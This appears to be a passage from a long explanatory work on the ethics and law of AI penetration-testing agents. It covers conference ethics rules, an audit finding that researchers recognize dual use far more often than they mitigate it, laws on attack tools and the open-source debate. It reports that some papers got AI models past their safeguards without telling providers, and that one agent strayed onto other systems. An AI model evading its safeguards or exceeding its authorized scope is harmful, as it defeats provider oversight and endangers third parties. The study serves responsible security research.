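In 2021 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) accepted a paper for which researchers had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel's maintainers without the maintainers' consent. After the controversy, S&P and USENIX Security set up committees to examine papers that reviewers flag as ethically doubtful. Written requirements have also grown, but unevenly. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the rules for 2026. "Conditional" in the table means that the conference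 only encourages the item, or requires it only of some papers.

| Conference, 2026 | Separate ethics section | Analysis of harms and benefits | Steps to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IEEE S&P | Yes, but it may say "None" | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Yes | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No | Yes | No |
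| ACM AsiaCCS | No | No | No |

Only USENIX Security required every paper to cover mitigations (steps that reduce harm). EuroS&P required only a discussion of ethics, and AsiaCCS dealt with ethics in a sentence or two. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* asks for an ethics section only if a paper raises concerns, and follows the USENIX policy on the details.

USENIX also wanted authors to list the harms they had not mitigated and to give separate reasons for doing the research and for publishing it. Authors who had mitigated nothing could therefore comply by saying so, and the reviewers would decide whether that was acceptable. This rule is sensible because some harms have no remedy, and requiring one would encourage authors to make one up.

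The two oldest sets of strict ethics rules changed in opposite directions for 2027. USENIX no longer requires an ethics section, though it strongly encourages one and its reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy now asks anyone who presents a new tool or attack to discuss in detail whether and how people could use it for harm. USENIX gives no reason for its change, but one conference chair told Hantke and colleagues that almost everyone hated the old requirement. They also report that USENIX rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round under that requirement, for the 2025 conference, mainly because the section was missing.

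### An audit of 54 papers

Happe and Cito, who built some of the first hacking agents, checked what papers on such agents report. On June 8, 2026, they searched Scopus, a database of published research, found 215 candidates and kept 35. Much of this work appears only as preprints, so they also went through 186 papers that cite either of two early studies and kept another 19. To qualify, a paper had to present a system in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks, and report results from running it. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, programs that only write exploits and agents that only solve hacking puzzles.

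Happe and Cito scored the papers on eleven dimensions. They derived ten from the Menlo principles and the conference rules, and added one about future models. Happe did the coding and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the same papers from the same instructions, and the two researchers reviewed every disagreement. The table gives the number of papers for nine of the dimensions.

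| What the paper does | Fully | Partly | Not at all | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses ethics (fully = in its own section) | 20 | 17 | 17 | – |
| Names the people affected and their benefits | 30 | 24 | 0 | – |
| Weighs benefits against harms | 4 | 20 | 30 | – |
| Recognizes dual use | 19 | 12 | 23 | – |
| Considers the effect of future models | 2 | 7 | 45 | – |
| Protects the experiment and its target | 18 | 31 | 5 | – |
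| Mentions an ethics review | 0 | 1 | 9 | 44 |
| Reports new vulnerabilities to the maker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Advises defenders | 4 | 13 | 37 | – |

The remaining two dimensions are the release of the agent and the model's safeguards. Twenty-one papers (39%) came with public source code, and another six printed their attack prompts. Four withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons, and 23 didn't mention whether it was available. Nine papers (17%) described getting past a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's provider.

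Forty-nine papers (91%) described a protection for their own experiments, such as an isolated network or human approval. These measures prevent accidents but not deliberate misuse, which authors considered much less. Thirty-nine papers justified their agent by citing a shortage of testers or a wish to make security testing more widely available, but only 17 included attackers among the people the work would affect. Better models have greatly strengthened Happe and Cito's own agent, cochise, but only two papers noted that such models would make the agents they presented easier to abuse.

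Authors who recognized dual use were no more secretive than those who didn't. Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 70% recognized it, compared with 44% of the others. Peer review doesn't seem to have led to more discussion of ethics. The preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as the published papers, though with 19 papers in one group and 35 in the other, the difference could be chance.

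### Where the 4:1 ratio comes from

Happe and Cito's main result is that papers recognized dual use about four times as often as they reported a concrete mitigation. Thirty-one papers (57%) recognized dual use at least partly, and eight (15%) reported a mitigation.

They counted a mitigation as concrete if the authors had reported a vulnerability or a safeguard bypass to someone who could fix it, restricted access for security reasons, or given defenders advice specific to AI attackers. One paper reported a vulnerability, none reported a bypass, four restricted access and four gave specific advice. One paper took two of these measures, so eight papers took at least one. One of the eight never mentioned dual use, so only seven of the 31 papers that recognized the danger did anything concrete about it.

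Happe and Cito also worked out the most charitable reading they could. Counting generic advice, such as hardening systems, raises the number of papers with a mitigation from 8 to 18. (One row of their results has 17, but their subgroups add up to 18.) They then assumed that researchers had withheld their code to prevent abuse in the 23 papers that give no information about it. Three of these were already among the 18, so the total becomes 38. Finally, they assumed that anyone who protected the experiment had also understood the potential for misuse, which adds 21 papers to the original 31. On this reading, 52 papers show an understanding of potential misuse and 38 have a mitigation, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.

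Both ratios can be right because the first compares what authors wrote down, while the second allows for what they may have had in mind. The second relies on generous assumptions. People use isolated networks because they fear accidents, and they keep code private for many reasons, including embarrassment about its quality. A ratio based on authors' real intentions would probably lie between the two, but a reviewer can only judge what is on the page, so the 4:1 ratio is the better guide for reviewing. Even the generous assumptions leave at least 14 papers whose authors saw a danger and did nothing about it.

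The audit covers only what papers report, so it would miss a researcher who telephoned a model's provider but left the call out of the paper. One person did most of the coding, and five of the 54 papers are Happe and Cito's own, though they published their coding instructions so that others can repeat the work. The numbers are also small. Seven of the 31 papers that recognized dual use took a concrete measure, compared with one of the other 23. If recognition made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. If generic advice also counts, the figures are 16 of 31 and 2 of 23, a gap much less likely to arise by chance.

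Most of the papers also predate the 2026 rules, so their authors did not break them. The audit gives a baseline, and repeating it in two years could show whether the rules worked. Happe and Cito expect little improvement, because authors can satisfy most of the requirements with a discussion. Interviews by Hantke and colleagues partly support this view. Two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. But more than half of the interviewees said the section made them reflect on their work, and one had thought harder about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. Compulsory sections seem to prompt some real thought, which is worth having even if it doesn't lead to a mitigation.

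### Telling the model's maker

The failure to report safeguard bypasses goes back to the two early studies behind the preprint search, one of which is Happe and Cito's own. For three papers, the researchers contacted a provider about dangerous capabilities they had seen, but not about a bypass. Researchers apparently treat a model's refusal as a nuisance to get around before the real experiment.

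Happe and Cito want researchers to report bypasses much as they report software flaws, giving the provider time to respond before the method becomes widely known. A closed model is in one respect easier to fix than the booking software, because the provider can change its filters for everyone at once without waiting for several hundred clinics to install an update.

The comparison with software flaws is weaker in other respects. Some bypasses rely on a false claim of permission, and a provider can't block these without also refusing honest testers. The maker of an open-weight model can improve the next version but can't change copies that people have already downloaded. A researcher who reports a bypass may also be admitting that they broke the provider's terms. USENIX expects authors who break terms of service to have weighed the risks beforehand, but accepts that some will leave out the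 details.

A report still takes only one email, and the provider may learn something from it, so researchers should report a method if it is new or works widely. Providers could encourage this by promising not to close the accounts of people who report. HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research may not protect the tester, since she was examining a booking site. If she can get verified access, she should apply for it before trying to get around a refusal.

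### A checklist and two drafts

Happe and Cito turned the conference rules into a checklist for authors. The one below draws on theirs and on the USENIX guidelines.

1. List everyone the agent could affect, including people whom somebody else might attack with it. As *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) points out, nobody can reason about effects before knowing who is there to be affected.
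2. Describe at least one realistic case of misuse, with the likely attacker, target and cost.
3. Separate the steps that made the experiment safe from the steps that hinder misuse after publication.
4. Give defenders something they can use against this particular agent, and report how well it worked.
5. State which vulnerabilities and safeguard bypasses you reported, to whom, and what happened next.
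6. Explain who can get the code and prompts, and why.
7. Estimate what a stronger model would change.
8. Consult an ethics board if the work involves people or other parties' systems, or if the agent can reach the public internet.
9. List the harms that remain, then explain why you did the research and, separately, why you are publishing it.

Suppose the tester's first draft of her ethics section contains this paragraph:

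> Malicious actors could misuse our agent. We ran all experiments in a controlled environment, and we intend the agent for authorized security testing only. We believe the benefits to defenders outweigh the risks, and we encourage the community to use our work responsibly.

Nothing in it is false, and it would probably satisfy a conference that asks only for discussion. Happe and Cito's scheme would credit it with recognizing dual use and protecting the experiment. But the paragraph would fit any of the 54 papers equally well, and it contains no mitigation. Her second draft, with invented figures, is better:

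> Someone who obtained our agent could use it against any clinic whose booking site has a similar flaw. In our tests it opened another patient's letter in 14 of 20 runs, at about $3 a run. Small clinics would bear most of this risk, because few of them have anyone who reads the server logs. We tested on an isolated copy and then, with written consent, on one live site, using only invented patients. The software company fixed the flaw before we submitted this paper. We also got past one of the model's safeguards and told the model's maker, which cannot change copies already downloaded. We are withholding our prompts, but a skilled attacker could still rebuild the agent from this paper within weeks, and a stronger model would make it more reliable. We are publishing because criminals already have comparable agents and clinics have no good way to detect them. We describe three patterns in server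 logs that exposed the agent in 17 of 20 runs. If these patterns had failed to expose it, we would have published the flaw but not the agent.

A reviewer can ask for evidence for nearly every sentence, such as the consent letters or the logs. The tester can also show reviewers the prompts, since USENIX lets authors confidentially submit material that they won't make public. Her last sentence matters because it names a result that would have changed her decision. USENIX's 2026 guidelines warn authors against deciding first and then looking for an argument to support the decision.

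The better draft is also riskier for her. A reviewer might read her estimate that an attacker could rebuild the agent in weeks, decide that withholding the prompts is too little, and reject the paper. The same reviewer would find nothing to object to in her vague first draft. Reviewers should therefore put the checklist's questions to authors who write vague statements, so that researchers don't lose publications for being candid.

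### Ethics boards and the comparison with biology

A conference reviewer reads either draft only after the experiment is over. University ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, examine plans in advance, so they could in principle prevent harm.

These boards, however, look for human subjects. Under the American rules, a human subject is a living person from whom a researcher gets data by intervening or interacting with them, or about whom the researcher gets identifiable private information. Testing an agent that attacks machines in a sealed laboratory involves no such person, even if a copy of the agent could later harm thousands of people. *The Menlo Report* recommends that boards consider the potential for harm to humans instead, but it acknowledges that boards often lack the expertise to recognize a risky computing project and may wrongly exempt it. For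 similar reasons, USENIX does not accept a board's approval as a substitute for the authors' own analysis.

A review board could still catch some problems. Happe and Cito found nine papers that might have benefited from a review and didn't mention one. In four of them, agents went over the public internet to reach practice systems set up to be attacked. Attacking those systems was allowed, but an agent with internet access can end up on other systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

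Biologists have rules for dual-use research of concern, which is work that someone could misuse to make a biological weapon. Happe and colleagues consider how these rules would apply to hacking agents. Boards with a specific mandate would judge how a new security model might spread and be misused before its makers published it, and the most dangerous capabilities would need stricter containment, as the most dangerous germs do. For example, if a model could sabotage critical infrastructure autonomously, researchers would test it only in isolation and would not publish it openly.

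They also give the main reply, which is that biological laboratories are expensive to set up and the work is difficult, and this limits how many people can misuse a published result. Using an existing language model costs little, copying software costs almost nothing, and someone who downloads an agent can start using it the same afternoon.

This is a good argument against relying on containment after publication, but it makes review before publication more important, because there may be no second chance. A board should also consider whether the work makes attacks cheaper. Happe and colleagues warn that even a small improvement with no scientific novelty can be alarming if it does. Cutting the price of a break-in from $50 to $5 might take no new science, and a board that looked only for dramatic new capabilities would let it through.

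A university board also has no say over most of the people who build these agents. The tester works for herself, and the developer of ARTEX needed nobody's approval to put it online. Hantke and colleagues mention proposals for researchers to register studies in advance and for institutions to share review boards. They also learned of an ethics advice service for authors, which closed because few people used it. A shared board with security expertise would be most useful if it also accepted independent researchers and answered within days. The tester could send it a page before her agent first ran overnight on the live site and another before she submitted the paper. The board wouldn't stop criminals, but it might notice that her agent had unneeded internet access while that was still easy to change.

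## Legal limits on making and sharing attack tools

Many countries punish people who make or distribute hacking tools, even if they never attack anyone. Nearly all of these laws depend on intent. If a tester publishes an attack harness with the instruction "Use only with the owner's permission," a prosecutor would have to show what she wanted or expected strangers to do with it, and that instruction would be only part of the evidence.

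### The Budapest Convention

Many of these laws follow the Budapest Convention of 2001, a treaty on computer crime with about 80 member countries. Article 6, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), requires members to punish the production, sale, distribution or "otherwise making available" of programs "designed or adapted primarily" for an offense such as illegal access or damage to data. The accused must have intended someone to use the program for such an offense. Members must also punish possession with the same intent, though they may require that the person had several such items.

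The wording is a compromise. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters debated at length whether to cover only programs made exclusively for crime. They rejected that option because prosecutors could hardly ever have proved that a program had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every program and relying on intent alone. They expected the word "primarily" alone to exclude most dual-use tools, and they added a requirement of direct intent to protect people who make products for legitimate purposes. A maker who merely foresees that some buyers will misuse a program doesn't have that intent.

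Article 6 also has an exception for tools whose purpose is lawful, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". The tester's harness fits this exception well. If a thief adapts the harness for crime by adding a component that steals card numbers from online shops, Article 6 can apply to his version without applying to the tester's original. The drafters also meant "making available" to include compiling links that help people find such programs.

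Countries may opt out of most of Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, provided they still punish the distribution of passwords and access codes for criminal use. The United States used this option for tools that damage data or disrupt systems.

A newer treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, would extend similar rules to more countries. The General Assembly set up a committee to draft it in December 2019, according to EU Monitor, and adopted the text five years later. Article 11 of the UN treaty closely follows Budapest's Article 6, including the exception for authorized testing. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Chart UN Cybercrime Convention Budapest Convention and Second Additional Protocol* (2025) compares the two treaties. They differ in basic terms, such as the UN treaty's use of "information and communications technology system" where the Budapest Convention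 uses "computer system".

About 70 countries signed the UN convention in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Signing alone doesn't bind a country to apply the treaty, which takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so anyone who wants to rely on it should first check the UN's treaty register. Security researchers have objected that the exception helps only people who already have permission, so it would not protect the patient who tried another letter's number.

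### The European Union, Germany and Britain

Article 7 of EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish the same conduct "at least for cases which are not minor", with a maximum sentence of at least two years. It doesn't require member states to punish possession. The directive's preamble says that even a tool particularly suited to attacks may have a legitimate purpose, so it calls for proof of direct intent, as the Budapest drafters did.

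Germany's section 202c, in force since 2007, has no written exception for testing. It applies to anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit that offense. Researchers feared that it covered their ordinary tools. The developer of KisMAC, a program for examining wireless networks, stopped working on it and blamed the new law.

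Three people, including a computer science professor and the head of a security company, challenged section 202c in the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court declined to take up their complaints because it saw no real risk that prosecutors would charge them. In its reasons, the court narrowed the law considerably. The law covers a program only if the developer intended it for crime and that intention is visible from outside, either in the program itself or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. A program that is merely suitable for crime is not covered. The court added that someone who obtains real malware for an authorized test lacks the intent to prepare a crime.

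British law is stricter. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, it is an offense to make, adapt or supply a program intending that someone use it for hacking, which is close to the Budapest rule. But it is also an offense to supply a program while "believing that it is likely" that someone will use it that way, even if the supplier doesn't want this to happen. The maximum sentence for either offense is two years.

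The word "likely" is hard to apply to a free download. Suppose 5,000 people download the harness and one in 1,000 downloaders is a criminal. The chance that a given copy goes to a criminal is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one copy does is over 99%. The Act doesn't specify which figure matters. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider what the program does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Its guidance contrasts sending a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with posting it openly.

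Under the guidance, prosecutors should also consider whether the tool is widely used for legitimate work. This favors an established program such as Metasploit over a new framework, even one whose author is just as honest. A tester in Britain would be safer releasing the harness only to people she has vetted.

### The NanoCore prosecution

The United States has no general federal crime of making a hacking program, although it does ban selling devices that are primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. Prosecutors instead rely on two older rules, aiding and abetting and conspiracy, under which a programmer can go to prison without accessing a victim's computer. Someone who aids and abets a crime helps another person commit it, intending it to succeed, and is guilty of the crime too. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, usually followed by some step toward it.

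The best-known example is Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas, who wrote NanoCore, a $25 program for controlling Windows machines remotely. It could record keystrokes, open files and turn on the webcam, and some commercial support programs have similar functions. He also sold Net Seal, which managed licenses for other people's software. In July 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, which carried up to ten years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware*, 2017). He was sentenced to 33 months in prison and two years of supervision (U.S. Department of Justice, *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware*, 2018). Nobody accused him of using the program in an attack himself, according to Graham Cluley's *NanoCore's author didn't hack anyone, but he was imprisoned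 anyway*.

Huddleston posted a notice similar to the tester's. The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One*, published before his plea, quotes a post in which he wrote, "NanoCore does not permit illegal use." He also disabled the copies of customers he caught hacking, and he later removed the features for recording keystrokes and stealing passwords. Angry customers complained that the program had become useless for crime. Some of them cracked his license system and gave NanoCore away.

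Prosecutors had to show that Huddleston meant to help criminals, and part of their evidence was that he announced and supported NanoCore on HackForums, a site with boards for beginning hackers. The indictment mentions the site eight times. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because HackForums had over three million registered users and also hosted boards on games and investing, and Huddleston had learned to program there. But he said he wanted school administrators as customers, and he would not have found many of them on the site.

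There was stronger evidence in whom Huddleston had helped. Zachary Shames, a college student, used Net Seal to distribute Limitless, a program that secretly records keystrokes. According to the indictment quoted by Krebs on Security (2017), Shames made at least 1,000 payments to Huddleston, and more than 3,000 people used Limitless to get into over 16,000 computers. Shames had already pleaded guilty. His payments were only about 4% of the more than 25,000 payments Huddleston received from Net Seal customers, but a person can aid a crime without making much money from it. Allison Nixon, a security researcher quoted in the same article, thought Huddleston had a strong financial reason to "play ignorant".

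The evidence of what Huddleston knew was probably decisive, despite his public warnings. He told The Daily Beast he suspected that agents had searched his computers for secret chats with hackers, found none and charged him anyway. Krebs on Security (2018) reported that prosecutors later produced Skype logs in which he routinely helped buyers work out how to compromise computers secretly. When he pleaded guilty, he admitted intending people to use his products maliciously.

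Because he pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much evidence would have been enough to convict him without the logs. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, did not see the government's case as an attempt to ban selling remote-control software, but he thought no precise set of facts separates a lawful sale from a conspiracy. That leaves honest programmers somewhat unsure what they can legally sell, especially if they can't afford a lawyer.

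A later Supreme Court decision, *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), reduces the uncertainty. Huddleston's bail lawyer had compared him to a gun manufacturer whose customer robs a liquor store. In this case, Mexico sued gun manufacturers, arguing that they knew some dealers supplied traffickers. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because knowing that some customers will break the law is generally not enough for aiding and abetting. The suit was civil, but the Court applied principles from criminal law. Someone who offers the same tool to the public on the same terms therefore has a good defense, unless they also help a particular user commit a crime.

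Answering users' questions may be riskier for the tester than publishing the code. Suppose a stranger sends her a log from an online shop and asks why the agent got stuck. If the log suggests that he doesn't have permission to test the shop, and she solves the problem without asking about it, her conduct starts to resemble Huddleston's in the Skype chats.

Prosecutors have kept using both rules. Dariy Pankov, who developed NLBrute, a program for compromising computers, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to give up $358,437, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Malware Developer Pleads Guilty To Conspiracy*. In May 2026, police in Ontario charged a man named Butler with offenses that included possessing a device for unauthorized computer use, while the United States charged him with aiding and abetting intrusion. Krebs on Security (2026) links him to Kimwolf, a network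 of hijacked machines. Those are accusations, but they show how one suspect can face a Budapest-type possession charge in one country and a charge under the American rule on helping in another.

### Cases involving AI tools

No one is publicly known to have been prosecuted in 2025 or 2026 for writing a free, general AI hacking framework such as ARTEX. The nearest case concerns EvilTokens, a paid service that used AI for fraud. In September 2026 London police arrested two men, whom Microsoft called alleged operators of the service, on suspicion of money laundering and of making articles for use in fraud. The latter is a different offense from section 3A. Both men were out on bail when *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reported the arrests.

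EvilTokens would be difficult to defend as a dual-use tool. Its operators sold it over Telegram as a do-it-yourself kit aimed at Outlook accounts, charging $1,500 to join and $500 a month (Roberts, 2026, *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*). Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes. The kit included ready-made prompts for searching a stolen inbox to find the people who move money and the best people to impersonate. A penetration tester might send a fake email with the client's consent, but would have little use for a list of targets for theft. If the case reaches court, the prompts could show purpose in the way the German court had in mind, because they make the intended use visible in the product itself.

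Using AI to write an attack program is different from distributing one. In Japan, a 15-year-old allegedly used ChatGPT to develop software for an attack that deleted more than 46,000 accounts at a video service run by Bandai Namco Filmworks. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that he faces charges of obstructing business, so he is accused of doing damage with the software.

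### How far a notice helps

The tester's notice would carry different weight under each of these rules.

| Rule | What a prosecutor must prove | Value of "use only with permission" |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Article 6 and UN Article 11 | The program is mainly for crime, and the maker directly intended a crime | Supports a lawful purpose, unless the program's features contradict it |
| EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | Much the same, at least in cases that aren't minor | Much the same |
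| German section 202c | A criminal purpose visible in the program or its marketing | Helps with the marketing, but hardly with the program |
| UK section 3A, intent | The maker or supplier intended someone to use it for hacking | Some help |
| UK section 3A, belief | The supplier believed that such use was likely | Little help, and possibly harmful |
| US aiding or conspiracy | The maker meant to help a crime succeed, or agreed to one | Little help against evidence of actual assistance |

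The notice could hurt her under the British belief rule because it shows that she had thought about misuse. That is a poor reason to leave it out, because everyone who publishes an attack tool in 2026 knows that criminals download such tools. A court would probably infer the belief anyway, and the notice at least shows that she disapproved.

A notice that software is for authorized work is weak evidence, mainly because someone who sells to thieves can copy an honest developer's notice word for word. It is more convincing if the software's design and the developer's conduct are consistent with it. ARTEX's skipped approval step and weak scope check fit poorly with its developer's statement that it was for authorized work, so a prosecutor could present the statement as a pretense. The developer could answer that he was careless, which is plausible for a new free program and would not prove criminal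 intent.

The scope check in the tester's harness shows what she built the harness for, even though a thief could delete the check. She should also keep her design notes and her replies to users. If anyone questions her purpose, these records will be much better evidence than the notice.

### Export controls

Export law is the main exception to the rule about intent, because a government can require a license to export a tool even if its maker has good motives. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its control list. Western companies had been selling spying tools to repressive governments, and the members wanted to be able to stop these sales. The arrangement isn't legally binding, so each country writes the list into its own law.

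The rule covered systems and programs for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. It did not cover the intrusion software itself, though Happe and colleagues describe the rule as a control on such software. An AI framework that writes and launches exploits might well count as a program for generating and delivering intrusion software.

Researchers objected most to the control on technology, which can include written know-how. An explanation of how to exploit a new flaw might count, so a researcher in Ohio might need a license before telling a software company in Finland about a flaw in its product. According to Happe and colleagues, critics argued that the rules hindered routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and running international bug bounties. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest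 in Japan because of legal complications. The US Commerce Department published a draft rule that May, received hundreds of mostly critical comments, and abandoned it.

In December 2017 the Wassenaar members narrowed the controls. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents, and they replaced the broad word "operation" with "command and control". The United States adopted a version of the narrower rule, which took effect in 2022 and includes a license exception for many security exports. The change solved most of the problem for people reporting flaws, but it helped less with sending a complete attack framework to a colleague abroad, which is neither disclosure nor incident response.

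EU Regulation 2021/821 applies the Wassenaar list throughout the European Union. It also lets authorities require a license for an unlisted surveillance tool by telling the exporter that a buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The regulation's definition of an export includes making software available electronically to people outside the EU. Read alone, this definition would cover a public code repository, since anyone in the world can download from it.

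The control list, however, exempts software "in the public domain", which here means software available without restrictions on sharing it further. Ordinary copyright doesn't count as such a restriction. American rules similarly exclude most published software, so a public repository normally needs no export license. The tester's notice shouldn't change this, because it limits how people use the harness, not whether they may share it. She could lose the exemption if her license forbade users to share copies.

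Export law can make the more cautious way of releasing a tool the more burdensome one. She probably needs no license to post the harness publicly, where thieves can also get it, but she may need one to send it privately to twelve vetted testers in other countries. The American exception reduces the problem, but a one-person firm would still have to work out whether it applies to each recipient. Governments could fix this by exempting transfers between identified security professionals for authorized testing.

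### Research exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two exemptions that a researcher might hope to use. One of them, Article 2(6), excludes a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone built it and put it into use. The word "sole" is a problem for the tester, who built her harness for a paying client and wrote the paper afterward. A university group that used its agent only for experiments would fit much better.

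Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. This exclusion therefore covers her work on the isolated copy of the booking site, but not testing in real-world conditions, which may well include the nights on the clinic's live site.

Happe and colleagues doubt that either exemption still applies once an agent is published. They argue that releasing an agent under an open-source license could count as putting it into service, and the Act would then apply if the agent were "high-risk". The Act defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, or for one's own use, in the EU for its intended purpose. Offering an agent for download with instructions arguably meets that definition, but no court has settled the question.

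Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, belong to a prohibited category or fall under certain transparency rules. A penetration-testing agent is unlikely to be high-risk just because it attacks computers. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, education and safety components of critical infrastructure, and the Act's preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity from the infrastructure category.

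The prohibitions deserve more attention because an open-source license doesn't lift them. Happe and colleagues point out that the ban on harmful manipulation restricts agents that profile people psychologically or trick them during a security exercise. The ban applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so it would rarely cover a fake email that teaches the clinic's receptionist to be careful. It might cover an agent that found out about her sick child and used that to frighten her into giving up a password.

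### GitHub's rules on attack code

A company can refuse to host an attack tool even if the tool is legal. On March 10, 2021, the security researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released fixes eight days earlier, but attackers were breaking into thousands of servers whose owners hadn't installed them. GitHub removed the code within hours, citing the active attacks.

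Some researchers accused Microsoft, which owns GitHub, of protecting its own product, since GitHub had long hosted attack code for other companies' software. Their suspicion was understandable, but the removal also had a safety reason. Tens of thousands of servers still lacked the fix, so publishing a working exploit would have helped attackers more than most such posts do.

In April 2021, GitHub asked for comments on new rules, which it adopted that June. The rules explicitly allow dual-use security tools and research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. They forbid using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example as the server from which a running campaign downloads its malware. In such a case GitHub may restrict the content, usually by requiring people to log in to see it. It treats removal as a last resort, and authors can appeal.

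Under these rules, the purpose of the code matters less than whether an attack is using GitHub at the time. GitHub may leave up a framework that criminals have copied to their own machines, but it can remove a harmless-looking file because a live attack depends on it. The rules suit exploits for a single flaw better than AI frameworks, because attackers need GitHub only once to copy a framework that stays useful to them.

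GitHub also encourages authors to describe potential harm in a project's instructions and to give a contact address for abuse reports. The tester's notice is useful for this if she adds an address and reads the messages sent to it.

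## Arguments for and against releasing attack tools as open source

The clinic's tester could probably put her harness online legally, at least outside Britain, but she still has to decide whether she should. If she releases it as open source, anyone may read, run, change and share the code. Security researchers have published attack tools this way for about thirty years, and some of their colleagues have objected throughout.

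### Metasploit and the dispute of 2019

In 1995 two programmers released SATAN, a free program that searched networks for known weaknesses, and critics feared it would help intruders. The argument revived after HD Moore published Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, in 2003. Security testers adopted it as a standard tool, but the argument continued. The mailing-list post *Defending the honor of...penetration testing tools* advertised a debate at a 2013 security conference between people who found such tools useful and people who thought them "detrimental for the overall health of the Internet".

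Supporters of release tend to describe the early fears about Metasploit as unfounded. According to SecurityWeek's *WhiteRabbitNeo*, people disliked it at first because criminals could use it, but later learned that criminals wrote their own exploits at least as fast and that testers had gained a quick way to check their own systems. The article gives no figures, and its point about speed doesn't address criminals who can't write exploits, who were the focus of much of the worry. Metasploit is also an imperfect precedent for an AI framework because its list of exploits was fixed.

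The dispute resumed on Twitter in late 2019. Andrew Thompson, who worked for the security company FireEye, argued that releasing offensive tools without restriction did more harm than good. FireEye investigated break-ins, so he had data on what intruders used. TechRadar's *Security community tools help intruders* argued similarly and predicted that intruders would keep using tools that testers and researchers release. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a blog post replying to Thompson, urged researchers to publish more. Another post, *Adding to the Dialogue*, defended Thompson by answering his critics' objections one by one.

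Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, reduced the dispute to whether it is ethical to release tools that make it easy for attackers to exploit vulnerabilities they otherwise couldn't. Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers need the tools, because many supporters of release think attackers could exploit the vulnerabilities without them.

In *Advanced Pasta Threat*, Litvak (2020) observed that very little evidence supported either side of the debate and set out to collect some. He worked at Intezer, which had a large database of code from malicious programs. He compiled dozens of public attack libraries in many variants, then searched for the resulting patterns in malware that investigators had linked to particular groups. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from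 other companies' reports.

Attackers at every skill level used public tools. The least skilled pasted in code they barely understood and forgot to remove text that gave them away. The most capable, many of them state-backed, built public code into their own tools. For two years, the spying group Turla began its intrusions with Metasploit. If an attack failed, investigators found only traces of a program anyone could have used.

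MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities*, a running list of attackers' methods, links dozens of groups to the public or commercial tools they have obtained. Hilt and Zahravi's *From Defense to Offense* describes how attackers use such tools: some run the code unchanged, some wrap it in a new delivery program once security software recognizes it, and some use it as a template for their own.

This work refutes the 2019 claim that serious attackers don't use public tools. It doesn't settle Caudill's question, because a group that borrowed code might otherwise have written its own. Litvak was undecided. He told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits was missing, and he doubted that tools for controlling other people's computers were beneficial, since they come with everything an intruder needs.

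### The case for release

*Misconceptions* argues that restricting tools "only handicaps the weakest and most vulnerable". A rich company can buy security tests or build its own tools, but a clinic with a dozen staff may not have the money or experts to do either. Happe and colleagues agree that agents could bring testing to organizations that can't afford it, and cite an estimate that the world is short of 4.7 million security workers.

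Even if the software is free, however, somebody has to separate real findings from false ones. In the PentesterLab example, most of the findings were still false after a second agent had checked them. The clinic's manager couldn't check the findings herself, nor could she repair another company's booking software. A free harness would mainly help small testing firms and software makers. The poorest defenders, such as the clinic, would benefit only if those companies passed on the savings.

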